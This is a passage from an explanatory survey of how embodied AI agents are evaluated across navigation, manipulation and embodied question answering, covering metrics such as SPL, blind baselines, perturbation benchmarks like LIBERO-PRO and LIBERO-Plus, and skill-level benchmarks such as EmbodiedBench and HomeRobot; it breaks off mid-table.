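# Evaluating embodied agents across navigation, manipulation and question answering: shared skill metrics and cross-task transfer

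## What are embodied agents tested on, and why are the tests separate?

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts from within a physical or simulated world. Examples include a household robot and a program that steers a virtual camera through a scanned building, since the actions of each affect what it sees next. A program that labels photographs is not an embodied agent, because someone else chose its inputs in advance. Research on embodied agents draws on robotics, computer vision and natural language processing, and since about 2017 much of it has concerned agents that take instructions or questions in ordinary language.

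Researchers have mostly tested embodied agents on one task family at a time, meaning a group of tasks with the same kind of goal and output. In navigation, the agent has to reach a place. In manipulation, it has to change the position or state of objects. In embodied question answering (EQA), it has to answer a question about a place, either by moving through it or by using a record of an earlier visit. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) divides tasks more finely into five families, with separate ones for agents that must point out an object on arrival and for agents that may ask for help on the way.

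### One episode of each kind

An episode, the unit of testing, is one attempt at one task, from a fixed starting state until the agent finishes or runs out of steps.

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room, the standard example of a dataset for instruction-following navigation. In one episode, the agent is told to go upstairs, walk past a piano and through an archway, turn right at the end of a hallway, and wait by the moose antlers on the wall. The agent sees first-person images of a real building, which the simulator assembles from panoramic photographs. At each step it can turn the camera, jump to a neighbouring spot where a panorama exists, or stop. The spots are about 2.25 m apart, and a route takes four to six jumps. The agent succeeds if it stops less than 3 m from the goal, measured along the shortest route through the building.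 Its path and final heading don't affect the result, so an agent that reached the antlers without passing the piano would still succeed.

An agent's action interface is the set of commands it can use, and the same instructions can be paired with very different interfaces. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) moved the Room-to-Room instructions into continuous 3D reconstructions of the same buildings, where the agent could only go forward 0.25 m, turn 15 degrees or stop. An average route took about 56 actions. The agent could get stuck on furniture and no longer received its exact position. The best agent in the paper reached the goal in roughly a third of episodes in unfamiliar buildings. Some later agents act at a level between the original interface and this one. *NavJev* (2026), for instance, describes an agent that takes twelve colour-and-depth views covering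 the full circle, identifies reachable waypoints, and picks one or stops. In interfaces of this kind, a local controller carries out the small movements, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026).

*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) starts each EQA episode by placing an agent at a random spot in a synthetic house and asking it a question, such as what colour the car is. The agent has one colour camera and no map. It can move and turn, and must eventually stop and answer. The car is probably out of sight at the start, so a good agent will head for the garage, look at the car and reply "orange". Das and colleagues generated the questions from templates, which they could run as small programs on the house's annotations to get the correct answers. Researchers then scored the agent on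 how far from the car it ended up and whether its answer was right, as *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) explains.

Later EQA tests loosened this set-up. *OpenEQA*, by Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, lets the agent either explore or answer from episodic memory, a record of an earlier tour such as a pair of smart glasses might make. In the memory version, the agent doesn't move and outputs only text. People wrote the more than 1,600 questions, which cover over 180 real environments. The answers are free-form, so a language model grades them, because human grading would be slow and expensive. Evaluators also tend to reset the agent's memory between episodes, as *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026) points out, so an agent that gets two questions about the same house starts the second with no memory of the house.

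In tabletop manipulation, the robot's base stays still. For example, a robot arm might be instructed to put a bowl on a plate. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) sets out the usual formulation, in which the agent receives images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. The agent outputs an action chunk, a short run of future motions that the robot executes before the model produces the next one. Each motion is a target pose for the gripper or a target for each joint. The episode succeeds if the bowl ends up on the plate within the time limit. LIBERO, the benchmark most often reported in papers on such systems, groups tasks for a simulated Franka arm into suites that test spatial layout, objects, goals and long sequences of steps.

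Mobile manipulation combines navigation with handling objects. Francis and colleagues give an example instruction from CHAI, a household dataset: "Go to the kitchen and put the cup on the sink." Working from what it can see, the agent has to reach the kitchen, find the cup, pick it up and set it down in the right place. CHAI has a single "interact" command for all handling, while ALFRED, another household dataset, has separate commands such as "pick up", "open" and "turn on". In ALFRED, the agent must also select the region of its camera image that shows the object. If the command and the object are right, the simulator performs the grasp, so the agent never controls a gripper. Success depends on the final state of the objects, and some mistakes can't be undone, such as slicing the wrong tomato.

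### From episodes to scores

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent meets the task's success condition. The equivalent for EQA is answer accuracy, the share of questions the agent answers correctly.

Navigation researchers often also report oracle success, which counts an episode as successful if the agent came close enough to the goal at any point, even if it stopped somewhere else. In the unfamiliar test buildings of Room-to-Room, the best agent that Anderson and colleagues trained had a success rate of 20.4% and an oracle success rate of 26.6%. So it failed to stop near the goal in almost a quarter of the episodes in which it got there. People following the same instructions in the simulator scored 86.4% and 90.2%, so they rarely made that mistake.

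Some early navigation tests ended the episode automatically as soon as the agent got close to the goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported the consensus of a working group of navigation researchers, who recommended against this. The group argued that an agent might stumble on the goal without recognising it, so it should have to declare that it is done. They also wanted distances measured along the shortest walkable path, because an agent on the wrong side of a wall can be close to the goal in a straight line but far from it on foot.

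The same group proposed success weighted by path length (SPL), which became a common navigation score:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N}, \qquad c_k = s_k \times \frac{d_k}{\max(d_k,\, a_k)}$$

Here *N* is the number of episodes and *c* is what each episode contributes. Within an episode, *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *d* is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and *a* is the length of the path the agent took. The maximum in the denominator keeps the fraction from exceeding 1 when an agent stops slightly short of the goal but within the allowed distance. Three invented episodes show how it works:

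| Episode | Shortest path | Path taken | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 m | 10 m | stops at the goal | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| B | 6 m | 12 m | stops at the goal | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| C | 9 m | 15 m | passes the goal, stops two rooms later | 0 |

SPL is (0.80 + 0.50 + 0)/3, or about 0.43. For the same three episodes, the success rate is 67% and the oracle success rate is 100%. SPL also combines failures and inefficient paths into one number, so an agent that takes perfect paths but fails half the time scores 0.5, as does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. The working group thought 0.5 would be a good result in complex, unfamiliar buildings.

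SPL suits some task families better than others. It requires a goal location, and many EQA questions have none. For example, an agent can see whether a lamp is on from several places in a room. SPL also depends on how far the agent travels, and in tabletop tasks the robot's base does not move.

For long tasks, a plain success rate doesn't show how much of the task an agent completed. An agent that finds the kitchen, picks up the cup and then drops it next to the sink gets the same zero as one that never leaves the hallway. Partial credit is a score for the portion of the task the agent completed. ALFRED reports success on individual sub-goals. ArraMon, a dataset in which agents collect objects and then arrange them, includes a placement score that runs from near 0, for an object left far from its proper place, up to 1. An early error can also ruin the rest of a task. To account for this,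 the evaluation for CerealBar, a collaborative card-collecting game, cuts each recorded interaction into successively shorter sub-paths and averages success over them. This measures what an agent can do later in a task even if it would have failed near the beginning.

### How the tests grew apart

The tests are separate partly because the simulators differ. *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared nine simulators released between 2016 and 2020. Developers built two of them, Habitat-Sim and iGibson, from scans of real places, and the other seven from the kind of 3D models used in video games. A scan looks like the real world, but it tends to fuse a room into one surface, with no separate cupboard door for an agent to open. Game models come as separate objects, which makes it easier to give them moving joints or to let an apple turn into slices. Habitat-Sim was also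 much faster, rendering about 10,000 frames per second on a single thread, compared with about 240 for AI2-THOR, the simulator behind ALFRED. A group that wanted to train an agent on millions of steps through realistic buildings had good reason to choose Habitat-Sim, while a group that wanted its agent to heat a potato needed something like AI2-THOR.

Francis and colleagues drew the same connection: manipulation tasks had mostly used synthetic environments because the photorealistic ones offered little to interact with. The limits ran in the other direction as well. Each scene in the first version of AI2-THOR was a single room, so nobody could use it to test whether an agent can find the kitchen. Newer simulators such as Habitat 2.0 and iGibson 2.0 have since combined movement through whole homes with objects that an agent can handle, but by then each family had its own datasets. Several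 of those in the survey by Francis and colleagues show how little they had in common:

| Dataset | Family | Simulator | How the agent acts | Average steps | Instructions or questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room | navigation | Matterport3D Simulator | jumps between panoramas | 5 | 21,567 |
| VLN-CE (the continuous version) | navigation | Habitat | short moves and turns | 55.8 | 13,425 |
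| EQA v1 | question answering | House3D | moves, turns, then an answer | not reported | 5,000 |
| CHAI | mobile manipulation | CHALET | moves, turns, one "interact" command | 54.5 | 13,729 |
| ALFRED | mobile manipulation | AI2-THOR | moves, turns, named actions on a selected object | 50 | 25,726 |

Even the two navigation datasets differ slightly. Krantz and colleagues could convert only 77% of the Room-to-Room routes, because some ran through holes in the 3D reconstruction or past chairs that someone had moved between photographs.

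Leaderboards then entrenched these differences. The goal locations in the Room-to-Room test set were kept secret, a sensible guard against cheating, and other groups could upload their agents' paths to a server for scoring. The server accepts only paths through one of the 18 test buildings, so it cannot score an agent that answers questions or moves cups.

Some of the separation was deliberate and solved a real problem at the time. The working group of Anderson and colleagues met because two years of rapid work on navigation had produced "a plethora of sometimes incompatible task definitions and evaluation protocols". Some researchers tested agents in buildings they had never encountered, while others first gave them the equivalent of days or weeks of practice in the test building. In computer vision, agreement on common tasks had led to fast progress, and the group hoped for the same in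 navigation. It therefore recommended SPL, the rule about stopping, and a set of standard scenarios. Agreement was only partial. The group's scenarios for the Matterport3D buildings required an agent to stop within 0.4 m of its goal, whereas Room-to-Room, which used the same buildings, allowed 3 m. The recommendations also covered only navigation, so they made navigation agents easier to compare with one another but offered no way to compare them with robot arms.

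The research communities also differed. Kadam and Parsa describe manipulation and navigation as two communities that long used different action interfaces, benchmarks and model types. EQA took much of its method from work on answering questions about still images. For example, Das and colleagues based their question generator on CLEVR, a dataset for that task. In 2021, Francis and colleagues wrote that the field evaluated its tasks separately, and objected that this hid the skills the tasks share.

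### The systems now under test

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one of the two kinds of system that matter most for the recent evidence. It turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The term dates from 2023 and Google's RT-2, which wrote robot motions as text tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. Manipulation VLAs now mostly predict action chunks, which are short sequences of actions, while most navigation VLAs still predict one step at a time.

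The other kind is a general-purpose language model that drives a robot through code or tools. It needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and control loop. The harness might pass the model a camera image, run the program it writes in reply, and return the result so that the model can correct its mistakes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. The action interface for such a system is program code or a list of named skills, and its test score reflects the harness as well as the model.

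Some single models have begun to cover more than one family of tasks. Uni-NaVid, from late 2024, handles instruction following, object search, EQA and following a person. UniVLA (2025) and Qwen-VLA (2026) each cover both manipulation and navigation. Evaluation has changed much less. Kadam and Parsa note that the UniVLA and Qwen-VLA papers still report manipulation and navigation results on separate benchmarks, and that robots that can both drive and grasp are trained and evaluated as manipulation systems. Qwen-VLA, for example, has one success rate for a simulated arm at a table and another for navigating a simulated building, but no task requires it to do both.

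## What do separate scores hide?

Francis and colleagues objected that testing tasks separately hides the skills those tasks share and fails to capture the progress of the field as a whole. An important shared skill is language grounding, which means connecting words to the objects, places, properties and actions they refer to. An agent needs it to find the kitchen, pick up the right cup, and answer a question about the sofa.

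The two claims need different evidence. One is that a single agent's scores on whole tasks don't show how good it is at the underlying skills. The other is about the field as a whole, where rising scores on several leaderboards don't show whether agents have improved at something general or only at each test.

### One score, several skills

Most embodied tasks require several skills at once, and an agent fails if any of them fails. Suppose an agent grounds its instructions correctly 90% of the time, moves reliably 95% of the time, and grasps reliably 40% of the time. If these failures are independent, its success rates are the products of the rates for each skill:

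$$\text{navigation: } 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86 \qquad \text{tabletop manipulation: } 0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.36$$

The agent understands language equally well in both tests, but someone who saw only the 36% manipulation score might well suspect that it understands language poorly. A better gripper that worked 80% of the time would double that score to 72% with no change in grounding.

Equal scores can mislead as well. Here are two more invented agents, again with independent failures:

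| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds the instruction | 90% | 60% |
| Moves reliably | 60% | 90% |
| Grasps reliably | 40% | 60% |
| **Navigation score** | 54% | 54% |
| **Tabletop manipulation score** | 36% | 36% |
| **Mobile manipulation score** | 22% | 32% |

Agents A and B tie on navigation and on tabletop manipulation, though they differ in every skill. Their scores differ only on a task that needs all three skills, where B scores higher despite being much worse at understanding instructions.

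In practice, failures are often correlated. For example, a dim, cluttered room makes a cup harder both to identify and to grasp. Such correlation makes it even harder to infer skills from scores. If an agent grasps successfully 40% of the time and succeeds at manipulation 36% of the time, its grounding success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, depending on how the failures overlap.

The claim about the field follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose a new version of the first agent grounds language 94% of the time. Its navigation score rises from 86% to 89%, and its manipulation score from 36% to 38%. Both scores would be the same if grounding had stayed at 90% but the motion controller worked 99% of the time and the gripper 42%. The leaderboards therefore cannot show which skills improved.

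Progress can be hard to judge even within one task family. *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021) reports that by December 2021 the best published agents succeeded in 78% of Room-to-Room episodes, against 86% for people. On RxR, which uses the same kind of indoor scenes but longer and more varied routes, the figures were 53% and 94%. On Touchdown, where agents follow directions through street panoramas of New York, they were 17% and 92%. All three datasets test instruction following, but a reader who saw results from only one could think agents were close to human performance or far from it.

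### Baselines that cannot see or read

A model can also score well without the skill a test was designed to measure. The simplest check is to remove an input the task is supposed to require. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) did this with published models for navigation and question answering in *Shifting the Baseline*. They kept each model's architecture, replaced either the images or the words with zeros, and trained and tested the model on the remaining input.

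In unfamiliar Room-to-Room buildings, the full agent reached its goal in 19.6% of episodes, and an agent that got the instruction but no images reached it in 22.1%. The image-free agent knew its previous action and which moves were available, for example whether a wall blocked the way forward, so it could make some use of an instruction like "turn right". An agent with neither images nor instructions reached the goal in 17.1% of episodes, slightly more than the 16.3% for a baseline that set off in a random direction. This agent could exploit patterns in the routes, which seldom turn left immediately after turning right.

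The image-free agent's lead depended on how Thomason and colleagues trained the agents. At first, the agents trained only on steps along correct routes. When they followed their own choices during training, and so explored more of each building, the full agent scored 21.8% and the image-free one 13.9%. So the full agent could learn to use its images, but it still scored no better than the 22.1% that an agent without images had reached under the first method.

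Question answering had a similar problem. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested methods that never entered the house. One of them looked up the most similar question in the training set and gave its most common answer, which was right 48.45% of the time on EQA v1. The best published agent scored 53.58% when it started 10 steps from the object, but only 44.32% when it started 50 steps away, which was worse than the lookup.

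The lookup worked for two reasons. All but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, where they were asked about other houses. The answers were also lopsided. Thomason and colleagues noted that half of the bathtubs in questions about bathtub colour were grey. Das and colleagues had tried to prevent this by removing the questions with the most predictable answers, but many with fairly predictable answers remained. A second question-only method in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* scored above 50% on questions about colours and rooms. It scored only 9% on questions such as what is next to an object, which were rare in training and had more varied answers.

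*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* confirmed that a question-only baseline had the best answer accuracy of the methods it compared, but found that the baseline navigated no better than random. It argued that the other methods' answers were more credible because they navigated better. That is a reasonable argument for reporting both scores, but good navigation doesn't show that an agent's answer depends on what it saw. An agent asked the colour of a bathtub can reach it and still answer "grey" based on the question alone.

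Better test design can close this loophole. IQUAD V1, another question-answering dataset, randomises the contents of its scenes so that the same question has different answers. Thomason and colleagues found that a model given both the question and a complete view of the scene answered 88.3% of questions correctly in unfamiliar rooms. It scored 41.7% with only the question, the same as guessing, and 43.5% with only the view. On EQA v1, the three scores were 64.0%, 48.8% and 44.2%, all far above the 19.8% from always giving the most common answer. A high score on IQUAD V1 was therefore much better evidence than one on EQA v1 that a model had combined words with vision.

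These agents date from 2018 and earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The check is still useful because a benchmark that a blind agent can pass does not measure any system's vision.

### Hiding words and objects

Zhu and colleagues left trained agents as they were and altered what they received during the test. They took nine navigation agents, six for indoor and three for outdoor datasets, and hid either the nouns in their instructions or direction words such as "left" and "stop". Hiding any word makes an instruction harder to follow, so they also ran a control in which they hid the same number of random words. The table gives the fall in success relative to each agent's normal score:

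| Hidden words | Indoor agents | Same number of random words | Outdoor agents | Same number of random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object words | 20–48% | 8–35% | 6–36% | 15–55% |
| Direction words | 11–39% | 3–14% | 45–90% | 8–23% |

The indoor agents used both object names and directions. The outdoor agents depended heavily on directions, and the performance of all three fell less when Zhu and colleagues hid object names than when they hid random words. Outdoor instructions often mention objects such as shop signs and painted walls, so these agents were ignoring much of what they had been told. Francis and colleagues concluded that an agent's performance could change with the mix of information in its instructions, but a success rate does not show this risk.

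Changing the numbers in instructions had little effect on some agents. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them, so that an agent might be told to pass a different number of doors or intersections, success fell by 11% for one outdoor agent but rose by 1% and 2% for the other two.

They then altered the indoor agents' images, painting over every object mentioned in the instruction using the average colour of its surroundings. An agent told to stop by the table could no longer see a table. Success fell by between 5% and 24%, but painting over the same number of random objects lowered it almost as much, with a difference of 2 to 5 percentage points. The agents still succeeded in more than 44% of Room-to-Room episodes.

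This led Zhu and colleagues to doubt that the agents matched words to the right objects. The agents did use their images, since flipping some views left to right cut success by 30% to 59%. But they may have relied mostly on directions and the general layout of rooms, and only a little on the table itself. An agent might still recognise tables and cope well without them, but the test shows that success on Room-to-Room was poor evidence of that recognition.

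### Robot arms that carried on regardless

The most striking cases are in manipulation. By 2025, many VLAs scored above 90% on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks were the same as the training tasks, down to the instructions, objects and backgrounds. Only the starting positions differed, by amounts too small to notice. A policy (the trained model that chooses the robot's actions) could therefore score well by replaying what it had learned.

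Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. They varied the objects, positions, instructions, goals and surroundings, and ran 50 episodes per task. Success fell from over 90% to zero in some conditions. All three models had scored similarly on the original benchmark, but in one set of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time while the other two scored zero.

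A policy told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of alphabet soup that stood in its place. When Zhou and colleagues removed the dressing and put nothing there, the arm closed on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the policy fetched the dressing much as before.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of ten models and seven kinds of change. The models were most fragile when the camera or the arm's starting pose changed. On the resulting benchmark of 10,030 tasks, π0 succeeded 13.8% of the time with a moved camera and 6.0% with a different starting pose, compared with 94.2% on the original tasks. Rewording the instructions did much less damage, lowering success by an average of 25 percentage points across the ten models in the initial study, the second-smallest drop of the seven.

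This could mean that the models understood the new wording, picked out a few keywords, or paid little attention to the instruction. Fei and colleagues thought keywords were an unlikely explanation, because some rewordings replaced an object's name with a description and still caused little loss. To decide between the other two, they gave OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction. Its success hardly changed on LIBERO's object tasks and fell significantly only on the long tasks. They also changed the goal, for instance from the alphabet soup to a tomato sauce in the same scene, and success dropped almost to zero. A policy might also fail here because it had never learned to grasp the sauce, but in the episodes they inspected, it usually carried on with the original task.

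Their conclusion that almost all models ignore language is too broad. A model that ignored its instruction would score the same when the wording changed, but OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 23.0% and π0 from 94.2% to 58.8%, so the text evidently affected what these models did. The drops don't show that the models understood the text, because unfamiliar text can also disrupt a model that has only learned to associate exact sentences with motions.

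Newer systems do considerably better on LIBERO-Plus:

| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | Reworded instructions only | Source of the LIBERO-Plus scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 23.0% | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 58.8% | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 79.5% | Fei and colleagues |
| π0.5 | not given | 84.4% | 80.8% | *CogACT2* |
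| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% | 83.9% | *RoboSeed* |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% | 91.2% | *ΔWAM* |

The last three rows come from papers published in October and November 2026, although π0.5 itself dates from 2025. *CogACT2* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026) tested models trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, so the gains do not come from training on the altered ones. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the highest overall score. All three models scored higher overall than any of the ten that Fei and colleagues first tested.

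Their scores on reworded instructions are harder to interpret. A reworded instruction keeps the same goal, so a policy that ignores the text can pass. *RoboSeed* states that its result does not demonstrate understanding of all language variations. A test that changes the goal but keeps the scene the same would better show whether a policy uses the instruction.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports success of around 98% on LIBERO-PRO's changed-goal and changed-position tasks for an agent built around GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. An agent could hardly score that well by repeating the original motions. Before the test, the researchers gave the agent strategy notes for each family of tasks, drawn from a separate practice phase, but the notes contained no coordinates or action sequences. The result shows that a current system can follow changed goals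 under these conditions, but not how many VLAs can.

Some LIBERO-PRO scores may have a more basic flaw. *RageVLA* (2026) cites two user reports about the benchmark's code. One is titled "Semantic (_lan) perturbation never reaches the policy", and in the other a user asks whether the changed-goal test has a bug. If the first report is right, the policy gets the original instruction in the rewording test, so a high score doesn't show that it can handle reworded instructions. This could affect results such as those in *GraSLA* (2026), whose model succeeded in at least 45 of 50 attempts on 36 of 40 tasks with reworded instructions. The reports don't prove a fault, and it is unclear which published results a fault would affect. Fei and colleagues ran their goal-replacement experiment separately, so the finding that policies carried on with the old task does not rest on LIBERO-PRO alone.

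### What 64 benchmarks score

The examples so far come from a few well-known tests. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, looked at 64 benchmarks to see which abilities each one scores. They divided an agent's work into five functions. An agent that has to put a cup on a shelf *perceives* where the cup and the shelf are, *anticipates* that pulling out the cup will knock over the glass beside it, *plans* to move the glass first, *acts* by carrying out the movements, and *verifies* afterwards whether the cup is standing safely.

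Chen and colleagues searched Google Scholar and publication venues for benchmarks with a public protocol, at least one numerical score and enough detail to classify them. They gave each benchmark one of three labels for each function. "Explicit" meant a dedicated task, score or controlled comparison provided evidence about the function. "Implicit" meant the task required the function, but only the overall result reflected it. "Not evaluated" meant the task did not require the function.

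The rules for the explicit label were strict. Giving an agent images did not count as testing perception. Anticipation counted only if the benchmark scored the agent's predictions of consequences, risks or future states. Verification counted only if the agent itself judged success or failure, so a simulator's automatic check that a cup was on the shelf did not qualify.

The corpus includes 23 benchmarks for agents that do things like browse websites, write software or predict video. Leaving these out gives a better picture of embodied agents:

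| Function | Explicit in all 64 | Explicit in the 41 embodied benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | 27 | 17 |
| Anticipate | 5 | 2 |
| Plan | 7 | 7 |
| Act | 55 | 39 |
| Verify | 3 | 2 |

Even the two embodied benchmarks for anticipation test models that predict what a robot will do. Neither requires an agent to compare possible futures, choose an action and then revise its prediction. If a robot knocks over a glass, most benchmarks record only that the episode failed, not whether the robot failed to foresee the accident or foresaw it but made an error in its movement.

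The counts depend on how strictly Chen and colleagues assigned their labels. They label verification in Room-to-Room as implicit, yet the gap between success and oracle success gives some evidence of whether an agent recognises that it has arrived. A looser rule would have counted that gap as a measure of verification. The corpus is also a selection that omits both EQA v1 and OpenEQA, so it provides little evidence about embodied question answering. Still, three of 64 is so low that a few different decisions would not change the conclusion much.

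### The case for separate task scores

Someone who buys a robot to clear tables wants to know how often the table ends up clear. A task score measures this directly, but a list of skill scores might not predict it, because skills and difficulties interact. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, such as a moved camera and a noisy image, over 2,000 repeated trials. If one change cuts success to 80% of its normal level and another cuts it to 50%, the pair would cut it to 40% if their effects were independent. The model consistently did worse than such predictions, so testing each change separately would have made the robot look more reliable than it was.

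Narrow tests also help isolate the causes of failure. In a tabletop test, a robot cannot fail because it got lost. ALFRED involves no real grasping, so a failure there must come from something else, such as language, navigation or planning. Francis and colleagues suggested combining existing tasks, but this can make failures harder to diagnose. In the invented example above, Agent A fails at mobile manipulation 78% of the time, and that score alone does not show which of its three skills caused the failures.

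Evaluations also need to be practical to run and repeat. Chen and colleagues note that fixed questions and offline tests are the easiest to reproduce, while results on real robots vary with calibration, control frequency, scene layout and human intervention. Scores for intermediate steps also require detailed annotation and logging, whereas a success rate is easy to collect and understand. A small laboratory can run LIBERO on a simulated arm and compare its result with dozens of others, which would be hard with a benchmark that covered a whole house and every skill.

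These are good reasons to keep task scores and narrow benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues also want to keep end-to-end results while adding measures that locate failures. But the argument about users has a limit, because the buyer needs to know how often the robot will clear her own table, and the score was measured on someone else's. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time on LIBERO, but 31.9% when its arm started in a different pose. To predict such a drop, she would need to know what the robot's success depended on.

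The experiments in this section also change Francis and colleagues' diagnosis, because nearly all of them took place within a single task family. Thomason and colleagues exposed the weakness of EQA v1 with another question-answering test, and Fei and colleagues found that robot arms did not respond to changed goals in tests that involved no navigation. Success rates hid the missing skills because agents could pass the tests by shortcuts. Putting navigation and manipulation on one leaderboard would not have removed those shortcuts, such as guessing that a bathtub is grey.

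Scoring each task separately limits what researchers can conclude about the field as a whole. However carefully they design a navigation test, it cannot show whether better language grounding there would also help a robot arm, because the test doesn't involve manipulation. Francis and colleagues proposed measuring shared skills directly and testing whether an agent that grounds language in one task can use that ability in another without further training.

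## How can a skill shared by several tasks be measured directly?

A skill-level metric measures one ability, such as language grounding, rather than success at a whole task. Researchers can measure an ability by labelling episodes with the ability they stress, scoring each stage of a longer task, testing an agent's decisions separately, or comparing episodes that differ in only one respect.

### Labelling episodes by ability

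*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 1,128 tasks in four environments by the ability each task is meant to test. EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat have household tasks and high-level commands such as "find an apple", which the simulator carries out. The other two environments have low-level commands. In EB-Navigation the agent moves or turns by a fixed amount, and in EB-Manipulation it sets seven numbers for the position, rotation and grip of a robot arm.

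A base group in each environment contains ordinary tasks. Every other group adds a difficulty:

- **Common sense:** the instruction describes an object indirectly, for example a refrigerator as "a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days".
- **Complex instruction:** the request sits inside a longer text, some of which may be irrelevant.
- **Spatial awareness:** the instruction identifies an object by its location relative to other objects.
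- **Visual appearance:** the instruction identifies an object by its colour or shape.
- **Long horizon:** the task takes many steps, typically more than 15 in EB-ALFRED.

EB-Navigation has no spatial group and EB-Manipulation has no long-horizon group. Yang and colleagues tested 19 vision-language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best averages at the high-level tasks, 64.0% on EB-ALFRED and 68.0% on EB-Habitat. GPT-4o had the best at the low-level ones, 57.7% on EB-Navigation and only 28.9% on EB-Manipulation. They also ran GPT-4o without images, which tests whether the visual-appearance group really measures vision:

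| Environment | All tasks, with images | All tasks, no images | Visual appearance, with images | Visual appearance, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED (high-level) | 56.3% | 58.0% | 46% | 52% |
| EB-Habitat (high-level) | 59.0% | 56.0% | 68% | 74% |
| EB-Navigation (low-level) | 57.7% | 17.4% | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| EB-Manipulation (low-level) | 28.9% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 19.4% |

In both high-level environments, GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the visual-appearance group without images. The difference was only three episodes out of 50 in each, so it could be chance, but the score should have dropped sharply if the group measured vision. When an agent gives a command like "find an apple", the simulator locates the apple, and in EB-ALFRED a text message also reports whether each action worked, so an agent can probably do well by trial and error. In EB-Manipulation, the harness supplies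 estimated object positions, which may explain why the visual-appearance score there did not change.

The causes of failure are another reason to doubt the label. Yang and colleagues examined 60 failed GPT-4o episodes from EB-ALFRED, ten from each group. Perception errors accounted for 4% of the failures, or two or three episodes, so most of the ten failures in the visual-appearance group must have had another cause, such as a missing step in the plan.

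A similar question applies to the spatial group, given more recent scores. In *EmbodiExp*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, in the two high-level environments. They then added a memory of what had and hadn't worked in other episodes of the benchmark, and froze it before each test. The model's average rose from 54.7% to 68.3% on EB-ALFRED and from 50.0% to 68.0% on EB-Habitat, matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's EB-Habitat result. These scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

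On EB-Habitat, the memory raised the long-horizon score from 40% to 70% but the spatial score only from 34% to 38%. The spatial gain may be small because something other than spatial ability limits the scores, such as episodes that no agent can finish with the commands available. The highest spatial score among the 19 models in 2025 was also 38%, and many scores were just below it. GPT-4o mini got 32% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 38%, even though their scores on complex instructions were 32% and 78%. The score of a person, or of a script that knows where everything is, would settle whether the test has such a limit.

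An episode's skill label shows which skill its designer meant to test, but success also depends on the other skills the episode requires. Comparing a labelled group with the base group doesn't isolate the labelled skill, because the two groups contain different tasks. In EB-Manipulation, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded in 14.6% of the base episodes and 35.4% of the spatial ones, which were supposed to be harder.

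### Scoring the stages of a longer task

Stage scores measure each part of an episode separately. *HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark in which a robot in an unfamiliar home has to move an object from one piece of furniture to another, such as a cup from a table to a couch. Some objects belong to categories that never appeared in training. The task has four stages: find the object, pick it up, find the destination, and place the object there.

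Each stage has its own success condition. In simulation, the robot has found the object when it is within 0.1 m of a suitable viewpoint and the object fills at least 0.1% of the camera image. Placing succeeds if the object stays still on the destination for 50 steps and the robot hits nothing on the way. Picking has a loose condition, since the robot's hand only has to come within 0.8 m of a visible object before the simulator snaps the object to the gripper. A high "pick" score in this simulator is therefore not evidence that a robot can grasp. Yenamandra and colleagues also tried a stricter condition, in which the arm had to move close to the object without a collision. A simple grasping method got close enough 79% of the time, but only 47% of the time without hitting something.

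A stage counts only if all the earlier ones succeeded, since a robot can't place a cup it never found. The best simulated agent, which received perfect outlines of the objects in its camera image, had these scores:

| Stage | Share of all episodes | Share of the episodes that reached this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Find the object | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Pick it up | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| Find the destination | 50.9% | 83.3% |
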